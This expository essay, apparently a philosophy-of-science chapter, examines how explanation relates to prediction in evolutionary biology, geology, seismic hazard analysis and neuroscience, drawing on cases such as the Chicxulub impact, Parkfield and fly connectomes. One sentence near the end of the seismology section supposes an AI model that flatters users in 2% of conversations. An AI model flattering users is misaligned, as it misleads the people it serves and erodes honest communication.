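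This criticism does not show that adaptive explanations are generally false, and many biologists thought it unfair to the best work. But they developed stricter tests, some begun before 1979. Geoffrey Parker, for example, asked how long a male dung fly should mate before leaving to look for another female. Longer mating fertilises more eggs, but each extra minute adds less and delays the next mating. Parker measured both effects and calculated that the best time was 41 minutes. The flies took about 36. An explanation that fitted any behaviour would have predicted no particular time, so it could not have come this close or left a five-minute difference to explain.

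Experiments can separate a trait from everything that normally accompanies it. In 1982 Malte Andersson cut the long tails of some male widowbirds in Kenya and glued the feathers onto the tails of others. To check whether the cutting and gluing itself had an effect, he also cut some tails and glued them back at their original length. The males with lengthened tails attracted more females than those with shortened or normal ones.

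Comparing species provides another test. If large testes help males whose mates also mate with other males, large testes should appear repeatedly in species with that mating pattern. Alexander Harcourt and colleagues found this across primates in 1981. Biologists have since learned to allow for shared ancestry, because ten related species that inherited a trait from one ancestor are not ten separate pieces of evidence.

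Biologists can now use genetic data to test whether a trait spread by chance. Chance affects the whole genome, while selection on a trait mainly changes the DNA that controls that trait. In the 2018 stick-insect study, Nosil and colleagues compared the region controlling colour and pattern with 16 to 40 similar regions in each of three data sets. The colour and pattern region had changed the most in all three, though in one the result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

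These methods work best for traits that still vary or that have evolved many times. They are of little help with the human chin, which no other living primate has. Biologists have suggested that it strengthens the jaw, attracts mates, or is a by-product of a shrinking face, but they can't test these ideas by experiment or by comparing chins that evolved separately. For such traits, Gould and Lewontin's warning still applies, and a convincing explanation may have only its plausibility to support it.

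### How much of Scriven's claim survives

Scriven was right that biologists can explain an evolutionary outcome that nobody could have forecast. The beaks of the cactus finches are a clear case, and the explanation is no worse for including a wet season, a shortage of females and two unusual matings. Biologists could find and test it without settling whether full knowledge of those conditions would have made the result predictable, as Hempel would insist.

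His conclusion that evolutionary biology aims at explanation *rather than* prediction is wrong. Biologists predict fossil finds, kinds of change and the next year's influenza, and they use predictions to distinguish good explanations from stories. They usually can't forecast a particular outcome over many generations when it depends on conditions they don't know or mutations that haven't happened yet. Health agencies therefore use explanations of how influenza evolves to choose a vaccine for one season, then review the choice for the next.

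## Geology: single past events and unpredictable earthquakes

Geologists often have to explain an event that happened only once, long before anyone could observe it, such as the extinction of the dinosaurs. Biologists, by contrast, could watch striped insects become more and less common in ten separate populations. Seismologists can explain an earthquake in detail afterwards but can't predict one. Engineers still rely on them when deciding how strong to make a hospital or a bridge.

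### The search for a smoking gun

Cleland argues that research into single past events usually has two stages. Scientists find a puzzling set of traces, the present-day effects of past events, and propose several hypotheses that would explain them. They then search for a "smoking gun", a further trace that one hypothesis explains much better than its rivals do. Scientists can use a smoking gun to choose only among hypotheses they have already thought of, which may not include the correct one.

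Experimenters typically start with one hypothesis, create the conditions it describes and see whether the expected effect follows. They then repeat the experiment with small changes to rule out misleading results. Geologists can't rerun an extinction, so they have to look for evidence that already exists.

Cleland thinks they can expect to find it because of what the philosopher David Lewis called the asymmetry of overdetermination. Most local events leave many different traces, and a small sample of these is enough to show that the event happened. But the conditions that precede an event are seldom enough to show that it will happen. In *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science*, Cleland (2002) gives the example of a baseball that breaks a bedroom window. Anyone who finds the ball on the floor can work out what happened from a few pieces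 of glass. Similarly, a criminal who wants to hide a shooting has to remove every footprint, fingerprint and flake of skin separately, but could have prevented the crime just by not firing the gun.

Cleland bases the asymmetry on physics. Broken glass does not reassemble itself, and waves spread outwards from their source, so the effects of an event become more numerous and widespread. This helps explain why geologists are confident that Yellowstone had a huge eruption 2.1 million years ago but can't say when Vesuvius will next erupt.

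For the same reason, Cleland holds that scientists should usually suspect a common cause when unlikely traces occur together. This is only a starting assumption, which later evidence can overturn. For example, the mass extinction at the end of the Permian period, about 250 million years ago, at first looked like one long event, but better fossils and dating showed two events roughly 10 million years apart.

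### What killed the dinosaurs

About 66 million years ago, an estimated 75% to 85% of species died out, including the dinosaurs. In many parts of the world, a thin layer of clay marks the extinction. Before 1980, palaeontologists seriously considered many explanations, including disease, climate change, a nearby exploding star, volcanic eruptions and a meteorite. Most suspected they would never know which was right.

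The geologist Walter Alvarez wanted to know how long the clay had taken to settle. His father Luis, a physicist, suggested measuring its iridium, a rare metal that meteorite dust brings to Earth at a known, steady rate. They expected very little, but the clay had about 30 times as much iridium as the limestone above and below it. Tests elsewhere in the world confirmed the excess.

Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust because most of it sank towards the centre when the planet formed. Asteroids and comets usually contain more, so a large meteorite could have supplied the iridium. Volcanoes were also a serious possible source, because they bring up material from below the crust, and eruptions were covering at least a million square kilometres of India at about the same time.

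Shocked quartz provided the evidence that decided between the impact and volcanic explanations. In 1984 Bruce Bohor and colleagues reported that the clay contained mineral grains with crossing sets of parallel fractures, which form only under enormous pressure. Geologists had found such grains only in meteor craters and at the sites of nuclear explosions. Later fieldwork did not support claims that violent eruptions could produce these grains or spread so much iridium around the world.

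| | Excess iridium worldwide | Shocked quartz |
|---|---|---|
| Meteorite | Explains it | Explains it |
| Volcanic eruptions | Seemed able to explain it at first | Do not explain it |
| Disease | Does not explain it | Does not explain it |

These two traces convinced most geologists that a meteorite 10 to 15 km wide had hit the Earth. The discovery of a crater of the right age and size at Chicxulub in Mexico mattered less than people often think. Cleland points out that a crater in one place would not by itself show that the impact had worldwide effects. Failing to find a crater would not have been strong evidence against an impact either, because ocean covers most of the Earth and new sea floor continually replaces old.

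Palaeontologists still doubted that the impact had caused the extinction, because some fossils suggested that species had been disappearing long before it. Peter Ward looked for ammonites, shelled relatives of the squid, in the sea cliffs of northern Spain. The closest one he found was 10 metres below the clay, so he concluded that they had died out thousands of years before the impact. He then searched a short way up the coast in France, where he found plenty of ammonites right up to the clay and none above it. They had evidently died out earlier in the Spanish waters while still thriving a few miles away.

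Fossil plants showed an equally sudden change. In North America the pollen of flowering plants was abundant up to the clay, and above it there were mostly fern spores. Ferns quickly colonise devastated land, as they did after Mount St Helens erupted in 1980.

### Were these predictions?

Cleland says these findings were not predictions in her strict sense, because none followed logically from the impact hypothesis. The Alvarezes found the iridium while investigating something else. Even now, nobody could deduce from an impact that there must be excess iridium. The meteorite might have contained little of it, geological processes might have scattered it, or the few exposed stretches of clay might be unrepresentative. Nor does excess iridium prove that there was an impact, because geological processes can also concentrate a metal that was once spread out. Half of all the gold ever discovered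 comes from deposits that running water concentrated in this way.

Ward said that he was testing a prediction. Cleland replies that the impact hypothesis didn't imply that ammonites would die out, since their close relatives the nautiluses survived. It also didn't imply that there would be ammonites near the clay in Spain. At most, Ward could expect that rocks somewhere would have ammonites just below the clay and none above, and nobody could put even a rough probability on that. She thinks such educated guesses tell scientists where to look but do not test the hypothesis. The French fossils would have been equally good evidence if Ward had come across them by accident.

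Turner (2013), in *Historical geology*, objects that this notion of prediction is too narrow. In a looser sense, a hypothesis predicts a finding if it makes that finding more probable than a rival hypothesis does. He also notices that Cleland gives two incompatible reasons for her view. One is that an impact might not have left extra iridium, in which case scientists can't predict it. The other is that the impact might have left iridium that later dispersed, in which case they could have predicted it, and the prediction was merely hard to test.

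An example with invented numbers illustrates what Turner's version adds. Suppose an impact would leave a detectable excess of iridium 40% of the time, and a worldwide epidemic would coincide with such an excess 0.1% of the time. Suppose also that one of these hypotheses must be true, and that they seem equally likely at the start.

| | Chance if there was an impact | Chance if there was an epidemic | Resulting probability of an impact |
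|---|---|---|---|
| Excess iridium | 40% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| No excess iridium | 60% | 99.9% | 38% |

The likelihood ratio for excess iridium is 400, because this finding is 400 times more probable if the impact hypothesis is true than if it is false. Finding no excess iridium has a likelihood ratio of about 0.6, so it would count against an impact much less than finding it counts in favour. Cleland observed this pattern in practice. Geologists still take seriously the idea that a meteorite caused the Permian extinction, although they have found no excess iridium from that time, and Ward did not give up on the impact hypothesis after his failure in Spain.

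Turner is therefore right that historical scientists make and test predictions, and Cleland is right that a failed prediction is often weak evidence against a hypothesis. Her claim about accidental discoveries also holds, at least in this case. Scientists had proposed the meteorite hypothesis before anyone measured the iridium, so they could not have adjusted it to fit the measurement. The iridium was use-novel evidence even though nobody had predicted it.

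Rossetter (2025) argues in *Prediction and Testing in Historical Natural Science* that some famous geological predictions resemble those of experimental science. In the eighteenth century James Hutton held that granite had once been molten, so he expected to find veins of it forced into older rock. He found them in Glen Tilt, a Scottish valley. In 1963 Frederick Vine, Drummond Matthews and Lawrence Morley combined the ideas that new sea floor forms at ocean ridges and moves away on both sides, and that the Earth's magnetic field sometimes reverses. If both were true, the sea floor should have magnetic stripes in matching patterns on either side of a ridge. Surveys soon found them. These predictions were much more definite than Ward's guess, but they concerned processes that operate repeatedly, so they don't show that scientists can make equally definite predictions from a hypothesis about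 a single event.

### Lost traces and borrowed regularities

Turner has also argued that the traces scientists need are often gone. Rock erodes, bones decay, and sea floor sinks back into the Earth. Almost none of today's ocean floor is more than 200 million years old, so if a meteorite hit the deep ocean at the end of the Permian, its crater has almost certainly disappeared.

Cleland replies that most traces fade rather than vanish, and that scientists keep finding new ways to read them. Turner had given dinosaur colours as an example of something palaeontologists would never discover. In 2008 Jakob Vinther and colleagues identified pigment grains in a fossil bird feather, and two years later two teams inferred the colour patterns of small feathered dinosaurs. The Scientist reports that Vinther's supervisor was sceptical when Vinther first suggested that such grains might survive, and that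 scientists were still debating dinosaur colours 15 years later.

This example shows that it is rash to call a particular question unanswerable. We can't infer from it how many questions scientists will be able to answer, because we hear about the traces that were found and not about those that were lost. We can't infer this from the asymmetry of overdetermination either, because it makes it likely that an event left many traces at first, but not that enough of them have survived where somebody can find and interpret them.

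In *Testing Times*, Ben Jeffares agrees that historical scientists look for smoking guns, but argues that they can recognise one only by relying on well-tested regularities about what causes such traces. Shocked quartz pointed to a meteorite only because geologists knew that impacts produce it and had reason to think that eruptions don't. Traces also change over time. To learn about an animal from its fossil, for example, palaeontologists have to understand how minerals replaced and distorted its bones.

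Cleland accepts that historical scientists use regularities but says these are borrowed tools, like radioactive dating, rather than the subject of the research. She adds that few regularities directly connect an event with its traces millions of years later. For example, archaeologists can learn to distinguish the marks that dogs leave on bones from those of stone tools, but the marks become harder to tell apart over time.

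This reply is right about what historical scientists want to know, but it does not refute Jeffares's main point. Scientists don't need a single law that covers 66 million years if they can combine several narrower ones, such as laws about how pressure fractures quartz and how well the fractures survive burial. Experimenters can test each of these separately. An explanation of a single past event can therefore rest partly on successful predictions about other things.

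### Did rocks in Oman refute snowball Earth?

According to the snowball Earth hypothesis, ice covered the whole planet more than once, for millions of years each time, more than 600 million years ago. Some geologists reasoned that this would have stopped the water cycle. Without rain or running water to erode the land, no sediment would have formed, so the rock record should have gaps from those periods.

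In 2002 Leather and colleagues looked for such gaps in northern Oman. Instead they found glacial debris interspersed with layers of sediment that had built up fairly quickly. Turner cited this as a rare case in which a failed prediction led scientists to reject a historical hypothesis. Cleland answers that scientists did not reject it. Its supporters had never agreed on whether the ice cover was complete or how hard the oceans froze, and the expected gaps depended on climate models that relied on many uncertain assumptions. Later geological processes might also have mixed up the layers.

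In 2007 another team measured how heavily water had weathered rocks in Oman and found evidence of liquid water on the surface, according to Live Science's *Snowball Fight Erupts over Frozen Earth Theory*. Professor Allen, a member of the team, concluded in Imperial College London's *New evidence puts 'Snowball Earth' theory out in the cold* that there was probably no full global freeze. *Questioning the snowball Earth* defends the hypothesis by explaining how glaciers could have kept moving on a frozen planet. Even a very weak water cycle would carry some moisture to high ground, where it would freeze. Over a long enough time the ice would become thick enough to melt at its base and flow, so glacial debris is not surprising even on a frozen planet.

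Researchers still use the Snowball Earth hypothesis. *A New Explanation for 'Snowball Earth'*, a brief from Harvard's engineering school, describes a study led by Charlotte Minsky of an ice age that began about 717 million years ago. Minsky and her colleagues assume that the planet was nearly entirely frozen and try to explain how the ice age could have lasted 56 million years, far longer than standard climate models predict.

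So Cleland is right that the Oman rocks did not refute the whole hypothesis, but they do count against the version in which the water cycle stopped completely. Supporters who switch to a milder version need separate evidence for it, and Currie describes one source in *Hot-Blooded Gluttons*. Roughly 100 million years after the last of these freezes, many new groups of animals appeared in the Cambrian explosion. Their ancestors must have survived the freeze somewhere, which is a reason to think it was incomplete. This evidence comes from how the two events fit together, as well as from the traces each left.

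### The earthquake that came eleven years late

Evidence about the past can also support claims about the future. Page objects in *When Glaciers Prophesy* that Cleland's account leaves this out. Page's example is Walter Broecker, who used ice cores to argue that deep ocean currents can circulate in more than one pattern and that a switch between patterns can change the climate abruptly. Several predictions from this hypothesis have proved accurate.

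Seismologists have also tried to predict particular earthquakes. They have had a good general explanation of earthquakes since Harry Fielding Reid's 1910 study of the one that destroyed much of San Francisco. The two sides of a fault slowly move past each other, but friction holds them together where they meet. The rock bends until the fault suddenly slips, which shakes the ground.

Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had occurred at fairly regular intervals at Parkfield, a town on the San Andreas fault in California, so it seemed the ideal place to predict one.

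| Year | 1857 | 1881 | 1901 | 1922 | 1934 | 1966 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years since the previous one | – | 24 | 20 | 21 | 12 | 32 |

The average interval was about 22 years, so in 1985 William Bakun and Allan Lindh of the US Geological Survey published a forecast that the next earthquake would come in 1988, give or take about five years. The Survey put the chance of an earthquake before 1993 at 95%. Scientists installed a dense network of instruments to record the earthquake and, they hoped, to detect any warning signs beforehand.

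The magnitude 6.0 earthquake came on 28 September 2004 and broke roughly the expected stretch of the fault. The forecast was right about the place and the size but wrong about the time by more than eleven years. The instruments detected no clear warning. In 1934 and 1966 a smaller earthquake had struck 17 minutes before the main one, but in 2004 none did.

Missing information about the fault doesn't fully explain the failure. In 2002 Jessica Murray and Paul Segall used measurements of ground deformation to test the idea that the next earthquake would come once the fault had regained the strain it lost in 1966. They calculated that it should have come by 1987 at the latest. This result is compatible with Reid's general explanation, but forecasters had drawn from it the simple rule that a fault gives way at the same level of strain every time, and that rule is evidently wrong.

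### From earthquakes to rates of shaking

An engineer designing a school needs to know how strongly the ground is likely to shake during the decades the school will stand, not the date of the next earthquake. In 1968 the engineer Allin Cornell published a method for estimating this, now called probabilistic seismic hazard analysis. Analysts list the earthquakes that could affect a site and estimate how often each kind occurs. They then use each earthquake's size, its distance and the local soil to estimate how likely it is to shake the site harder than a chosen level. Finally, they combine these estimates to calculate how often shaking is likely to exceed that level.

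```
yearly rate of strong shaking at a site
  = sum over all kinds of earthquake of
    (how many occur per year) × (chance that one shakes the site that hard)
```

An invented site with only two sources of earthquakes shows how this works.

| Source | Earthquakes per year | Chance of strong shaking from each | Strong shaking per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude 7 on a nearby fault | 1 in 500 | 65% | 0.0013 |
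| Magnitude 6 in the surrounding area | 1 in 50 | 4% | 0.0008 |
| Total | | | 0.0021 |

Seismologists have good instrument records for only about a century, which is too short to show how often the largest earthquakes occur. They therefore depend on the kind of historical research that Cleland describes. At Pallett Creek, near Los Angeles, Kerry Sieh and colleagues dug trenches across the San Andreas fault and dated the layers of peat and sand that past earthquakes had broken. They found traces of ten earthquakes, on average about 132 years apart. Most of the gaps were shorter than a century, but three lasted two to three centuries. The average is usable, but the gaps vary too much for seismologists to predict from it when the next earthquake will occur.

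Hazard maps often show the level of shaking that has a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 years, or about once in 475 years on average. The usual calculation assumes that shaking this strong occurs at a constant average rate, r per year, and that one occurrence doesn't change the chance of another. If we divide a period of t years into a large number, n, of short intervals, the chance of no such shaking in one interval is about 1 − rt/n. The chance of none in the whole period is then about (1 − rt/n)^n, which approaches e^(−rt) as n grows.

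```
chance of at least one in 50 years:  1 - e^(-50r) = 0.10

e^(-50r) = 0.90

r = -ln(0.90) / 50

= 0.1054 / 50

= 0.00211 per year
average time between occurrences:           1 / r = about 475 years
```

A 10% chance of strong shaking in 50 years corresponds to an average of one occurrence every 475 years. This is slightly less than the 500 years given by dividing 50 by 10%, because strong shaking will sometimes occur more than once in the same 50 years. Strong shaking can also recur less than 475 years after a bad earthquake, and the chance of at least one occurrence in any 475-year period is 63%.

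Building codes use these rates to set design requirements. Eurocode 8, a European standard from 2004, recommends that ordinary buildings withstand the 475-year shaking without collapsing. American codes once used the same level. They now generally start from rarer shaking, with about a 2% chance in 50 years (once in 2,475 years), and adjust it so that a building has roughly a 1% chance of collapsing in 50 years. Engineers take two thirds of the resulting value and convert it into a sideways force. For a short, stiff building, the code might give a design acceleration equal to that of gravity. If the building's steel frame can bend a long way without breaking, the code lets engineers divide this by eight, so they design the frame for a sideways force of an eighth of the building's weight.

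### When the maps are wrong

In a 2012 paper, *Why Earthquake Hazard Maps Often Fail and What to Do About It*, Seth Stein, Robert Geller and Mian Liu argued that such maps are much less reliable than their users assume. Their main example was the magnitude 9.0 earthquake off north-eastern Japan in 2011. The earthquake and its tsunami left more than 18,000 people dead or missing. Japan's national map had shown a lower hazard there than further south-west. The experts who made it had assumed that sections of the fault would break one at a time, in smaller earthquakes. The earthquakes in China in 2008 and Haiti in 2010 also struck places that maps had rated as relatively safe.

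Thomas Hanks, Gregory Beroza and Shinji Toda replied that one severe earthquake cannot refute a map of probabilities. If a map is correct, shaking should exceed the 10% level at about a tenth of sites over 50 years. This is fair, but it makes the maps hard to test, because neighbouring sites shake together and large earthquakes are rare. It also doesn't justify the assumption about the Japanese fault, which was a mistake about what could happen rather than bad luck. Geologists had already found sand that a huge tsunami carried far inland in 869, which was evidence that the assumption was too optimistic.

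Long records of shaking allow a partial test of earthquake hazard maps. In 2020 Leah Salditch and colleagues compared maps of California with 162 years of shaking reports and found that strong shaking had occurred less often than the maps implied. Either the maps overstate the hazard or California has had an unusually quiet period, and the record is too short to determine which.

In January 2024, the US Geological Survey released its latest earthquake hazard model for all 50 states, which includes nearly 500 additional faults. It indicates that almost three quarters of the country could experience damaging shaking. Where experts disagree, for example about which faults might break together, the model includes several alternatives and weights them by how credible the experts find them. Unlike Japan's map, the model therefore doesn't depend on a single assumption, but it can't cover possibilities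 that nobody has proposed. Building codes take several years to adopt such models. The 2022 edition of the main American standard, for example, used the Survey's 2018 model.

Engineers can thus act on an explanation of earthquakes without being able to predict one, because their decision depends on rates. Officials deciding whether to evacuate a town this weekend would need to predict the earthquake itself. But even the engineers need more than Reid's account of how faults break, which doesn't give the rate of strong shaking at a given school. Seismologists had to estimate that from dated traces, measurements and records. Similarly, a developer could plan for a model that flatters users in 2% of conversations without knowing which ones, but couldn't get that figure from the flattery team's circuit until someone found out how often users' conversations activate it.

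## Neuroscience: knowing the parts without knowing what they will do

Seismologists cannot open a fault and inspect it, but neuroscientists have maps of nearly every nerve cell and its connections in a worm and a fly. Such a map may still show little of what the cells do or how their activities fit together, so it may not be enough to explain what the animal does or predict what it will do next.

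### The speed of a nerve impulse

Nerve cells send signals as brief reversals of the voltage across their outer membrane, which travel along a fibre called the axon. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for this impulse, based on experiments with squid axons about half a millimetre thick, wide enough to fit a wire inside. The wire let them hold the voltage steady at different levels and measure the current at each. They worked out how much of the current came from sodium ions and how much from potassium ions.

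```
current across the membrane
  = C × dV/dt                   (charging the membrane)
  + gK  × n^4   × (V - VK)      (potassium)
  + gNa × m^3 h × (V - VNa)     (sodium)
  + gL          × (V - VL)      (a small constant leak)

V = voltage
n, m, h = numbers between 0 and 1 that change with the voltage,
          each at its own speed
```

The equations explain the impulse as a sequence. A small rise in voltage quickly increases m, so sodium enters the axon and raises the voltage further. Then h falls, which stops more sodium from entering, and n rises, which lets potassium leave and brings the voltage back down.

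Hodgkin and Huxley had fitted all this to an axon whose voltage they held constant, so no impulse could occur. They then calculated how fast an impulse should travel along one axon and got 18.8 metres per second, about 11% below the measured speed of 21.2. The equations also gave roughly the right shape for the impulse and the right length for the pause before an axon can fire again. Physiologists already knew much of this, but Hodgkin and Huxley had not adjusted the equations to fit it, so it was use-novel evidence. The equations were less accurate about how many ions cross the membrane during an impulse.

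Nobody then knew how the ions crossed the membrane. Biologists later found that they pass through channels that open and shut with the voltage, according to a history by the Marine Biological Laboratory in Massachusetts. Hodgkin and Huxley pictured potassium passing only where four charged particles had moved into position, which would explain the term n⁴. But they warned that the success of the equations was no evidence for this picture, since very different equations might have worked as well. They knew that a fifth or sixth power would have matched one of their measurements better, but kept the fourth because it was simpler. Potassium channels did turn out to have four parts that respond to voltage, but nobody could have learned that from the fit.

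The philosopher Carl Craver therefore argues that the equations describe how the membrane's permeability changes without explaining it. In 2011 he and David Kaplan proposed that a model in neuroscience explains something only to the extent that its variables correspond to real parts and activities. Others give the model more credit. Marcel Weber held that the physical laws behind the equations provide the explanation, and the opening summary of Huxley (2002) calls the model a mechanistic as well as a descriptive success.

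Much of this dispute goes away once it is clear what the equations are supposed to explain. They explain an axon's impulse by changes in its permeability to sodium and potassium, but they do not explain why the permeability changes. Hodgkin and Huxley made about the same distinction. They considered it established that such changes were enough to account for the impulse, and offered the equations for the changes themselves as "an empirical description".

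### A worm's wiring

In 1986 John White, Eileen Southgate, Nichol Thomson and Sydney Brenner published the first complete wiring diagram of an animal's nervous system, that of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. They had photographed thousands of very thin slices of worm under an electron microscope and followed each neuron from one slice to the next. The diagram included about 5,000 chemical synapses, the junctions where one neuron releases a substance that affects another. No one could work out from the diagram how the worm would behave.

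A photograph of a synapse shows that two neurons are connected, but generally not whether one excites or inhibits the other, or how strongly. It also doesn't show substances that drift between neurons not connected by a synapse. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs of neurons. The wiring poorly predicted how signals spread, partly because these substances carried some of them.

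The diagram was still useful to biologists who combined it with experiments. Even before it was published, Martin Chalfie and colleagues used it to pick out neurons that might make a worm back away from a touch on the head. They killed those neurons with a laser and checked which worms stopped responding. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* likewise treats a wiring diagram (a "connectome") as a guide to experiments that measure how neurons affect one another, because the diagram does not show those effects.

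### Simulated fly brains

By 2024 neuroscientists had a map of the wiring of a fruit fly's brain, and some made accurate predictions from it by adding assumptions about what the map leaves out. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. Other researchers had already estimated which substance each neuron releases, and so whether it excites or inhibits its neighbours. Every simulated neuron adds up its incoming signals, which gradually fade, and fires if the total reaches a threshold. The team had to choose only one number themselves, the strength of a single synapse.

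A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. The team simulated switching on each of 106 types of neuron to see which would activate a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis. They then used light to switch on the same types in living flies.

| | Flies extended the proboscis | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulation predicted extension** | 10 types | 1 type |
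| **Simulation predicted none** | 4 types | 91 types |

The simulation was right about 101 of the 106 types (95%), but answering "no extension" every time would have scored 87%. The better evidence is that 10 of its 11 positive predictions were correct, when only 14 of the types had the effect. Across all 164 predictions that the team could test, 91% agreed with experiment, or 84% if this screen is excluded.

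Some of the predictions were surprising. One group of taste neurons responds to weak salt, and earlier work had suggested that it attracts flies. The simulation predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding on weak sugar but not on strong sugar, and experiments confirmed both. Another group, in the antennae, connects directly to a neuron that triggers grooming. The simulation correctly predicted that this group would barely activate that neuron, which someone looking only at the direct connection in the wiring diagram would have guessed wrong. The simulation suggests that three inhibitory neurons may cancel the signal, but Shiu and colleagues had not yet tested this in flies.

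The simulation's errors are also informative. Its neurons are silent until something excites them, so inhibiting a silent one has no effect, and the simulation missed a type of neuron that seems to trigger feeding by inhibiting an inhibitory neuron. It also failed for a type that probably relies on drifting substances like those that complicated prediction in the worm.

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, added a different assumption, about what the circuit is for. They took the wiring of 64 cell types in the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. The cells' electrical properties and the strengths of their synapses were unknown, so the team set these 734 numbers by training the network to detect motion in clips from an animated film, using methods AI developers use. The training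 used no recordings from flies. The team then compared the trained networks with 26 published studies of real neurons.

Biologists already knew whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light getting brighter or darker. The median response of the trained networks was right for all 32, and the single network that detected motion best was right for 30. The networks also correctly predicted which two families of cells first detect the direction of movement. The training had not used any of these known facts. But the team chose motion as the task because so much was already known about it, so the networks' predictions for cell types that nobody has recorded will be a stricter test.

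The wiring and the task were both necessary. When the team kept the wiring but filled in the unknown numbers at random, the network still predicted brightness preferences correctly but did badly on direction. Even when the team trained 50 networks with the same wiring and task, the predictions varied for a cell that responds to upward motion in real flies. The cell preferred upward motion in some networks, downward motion in others, and had no preference in the rest. The networks that predicted the cell correctly were the best at the task, but their average error was only about 0.4% lower than that of the networks that predicted the opposite, so a single recording from a real fly would have been far more convincing evidence.

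Seung (2024) extended this approach in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, using the fly's wiring to predict that six more cell types help it see shapes, and left the prediction for others to test. The company Eon Systems has connected the brain simulation to a simulated body, according to Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*. Eon says the simulation is 95% accurate on motor behaviour. That figure matches the result from the screen of 106 cell types but not that from the full set of tests. To justify the word "upload", someone would have to show that the simulated fly behaves like living flies in situations its makers did not choose.

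The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* reports that neuroscientists still disagree about how much they can learn from wiring. The fly results show that they can learn a good deal about short chains of neurons between a sense organ and a muscle. These results concern how neurons respond when an experimenter shows the fly something or switches a cell on. What a fly will do over the next minute also depends on things like hunger, which the whole-brain simulation leaves out.

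### Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?

Lappalainen and colleagues could check their networks against decades of research on motion detection in flies. For most of the brain, nobody knows the right answer, so when a method produces an orderly result, neuroscientists can't easily tell whether they have learned how the brain works.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, got round this by studying something that people do understand, the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran early home computers and video games. Its 3,510 transistors act as tiny switches. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and reconstructed every connection, so a simulation could reproduce the state of every transistor and wire. Jonas and Kording had the simulated chip start up three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, treated each as a behaviour,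 and analysed recordings of the chip's activity as if they came from a brain.

Engineering students learn that such a chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the units needed to carry it out. An instruction might be to add two numbers held in small stores called registers. The adding unit is made of simpler adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods of neuroscience would lead to anything like this description.

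| Method | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Several distinct types | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Disable transistors one at a time | Some seem necessary for only one game | They do simple jobs, such as part of an addition, that have nothing to do with a particular game |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few respond strongly to particular brightness levels | The ones examined do not directly control brightness |
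| Compare the activity of pairs of transistors | Very weak correlations, but strong coordination across large groups | Very simple interactions produce this brain-like pattern |
| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms like those of a brain | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | Several influences between regions | Some are real, one is not, and a real one is missing in one game |
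| Summarise all activity as six patterns | Some patterns follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | The signals are real but say little about how the chip processes information |

The experiment with disabled transistors is the easiest to misread. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The other 385 mattered for some games but not others. A researcher who didn't know how the chip worked might conclude that some of these were dedicated to *Donkey Kong*. That finding would correctly predict what happens when someone removes the same transistors again, but it would be a bad guide to what they do, and Jonas and Kording think it unlikely to carry over to other games.

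Because the researchers already knew how the chip worked, they could tell false results from true but superficial ones. In a brain study, results like the clock signal and the *Donkey Kong* transistors would look equally like progress. The researchers could also rule out missing data as the reason the standard analyses failed, because they had every connection and every recording. Their simulation ran the games perfectly, so they could predict everything the chip would do, but the analyses still didn't recover its organisation.

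The obvious objection is that brains differ from microprocessors. They are noisy, their parts work in parallel, they can reorganise themselves after damage, and they evolved rather than being designed by a small team of engineers. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* adds that nobody knows whether the brain has a hierarchy of modules like the chip's. If it has none, failing to find one does not count against a method. Jonas and Kording agree that generalising from chips to brains requires care. But they point out that many of the differences should have made the chip easier to study, and they see little reason to expect the methods to work better on a brain.

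Their study shows that these methods can produce orderly, brain-like results that explain little about how a system works, but it can't show how often this happens in real neuroscience. They deliberately tested naive uses of each method, and they say they might have learned more from disabling transistors if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetical operation instead of starting a whole game. Chalfie's work on the worm supports this. He also disabled parts one at a time, but he studied one simple response and had a diagram to help him choose which parts to try.

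The warning applies well beyond neuroscience. The Transmitter's *Trading places* notes that researchers studying artificial neural networks often borrow or reinvent these tools, and some now test their methods on networks built to contain known answers.

### Does better prediction cost understanding?

Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, argues that prediction and understanding have become separate aims in the branch of neuroscience that models what neurons compute. One of her examples is the motor cortex, a brain area involved in movement. Engineers record its activity so that people or animals can move a cursor or a robotic arm by intending to. For nearly three decades, they could use a very simple model that assumes each neuron fires most for movement in one preferred direction.

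```
predicted movement = sum over all neurons of
                     (firing rate × preferred direction)
```

If a neuron that prefers "down" fires at a strength of 8 and one that prefers "left" at 3, the arm should move mostly down, about 21 degrees to the left of vertical. Anyone can see the rough direction without doing the sum. The model falsely assumes that all directions are equally represented. Researchers later trained an artificial neural network for the same job. It moved the cursor to its targets faster and was less affected by day-to-day changes in the recordings, but its builders can't say in words how firing relates to movement.

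Research on vision has followed the same pattern. Early models of neurons in the eye added up the light falling on some areas and subtracted the light falling on others. They worked for dots and bars but failed for natural scenes. In 2016 Lane McIntosh and colleagues trained a neural network on the responses of retinal neurons to moving images, and it predicted responses to natural scenes well. Even when trained only on flickering noise, it predicted these responses fairly well, unlike earlier models.

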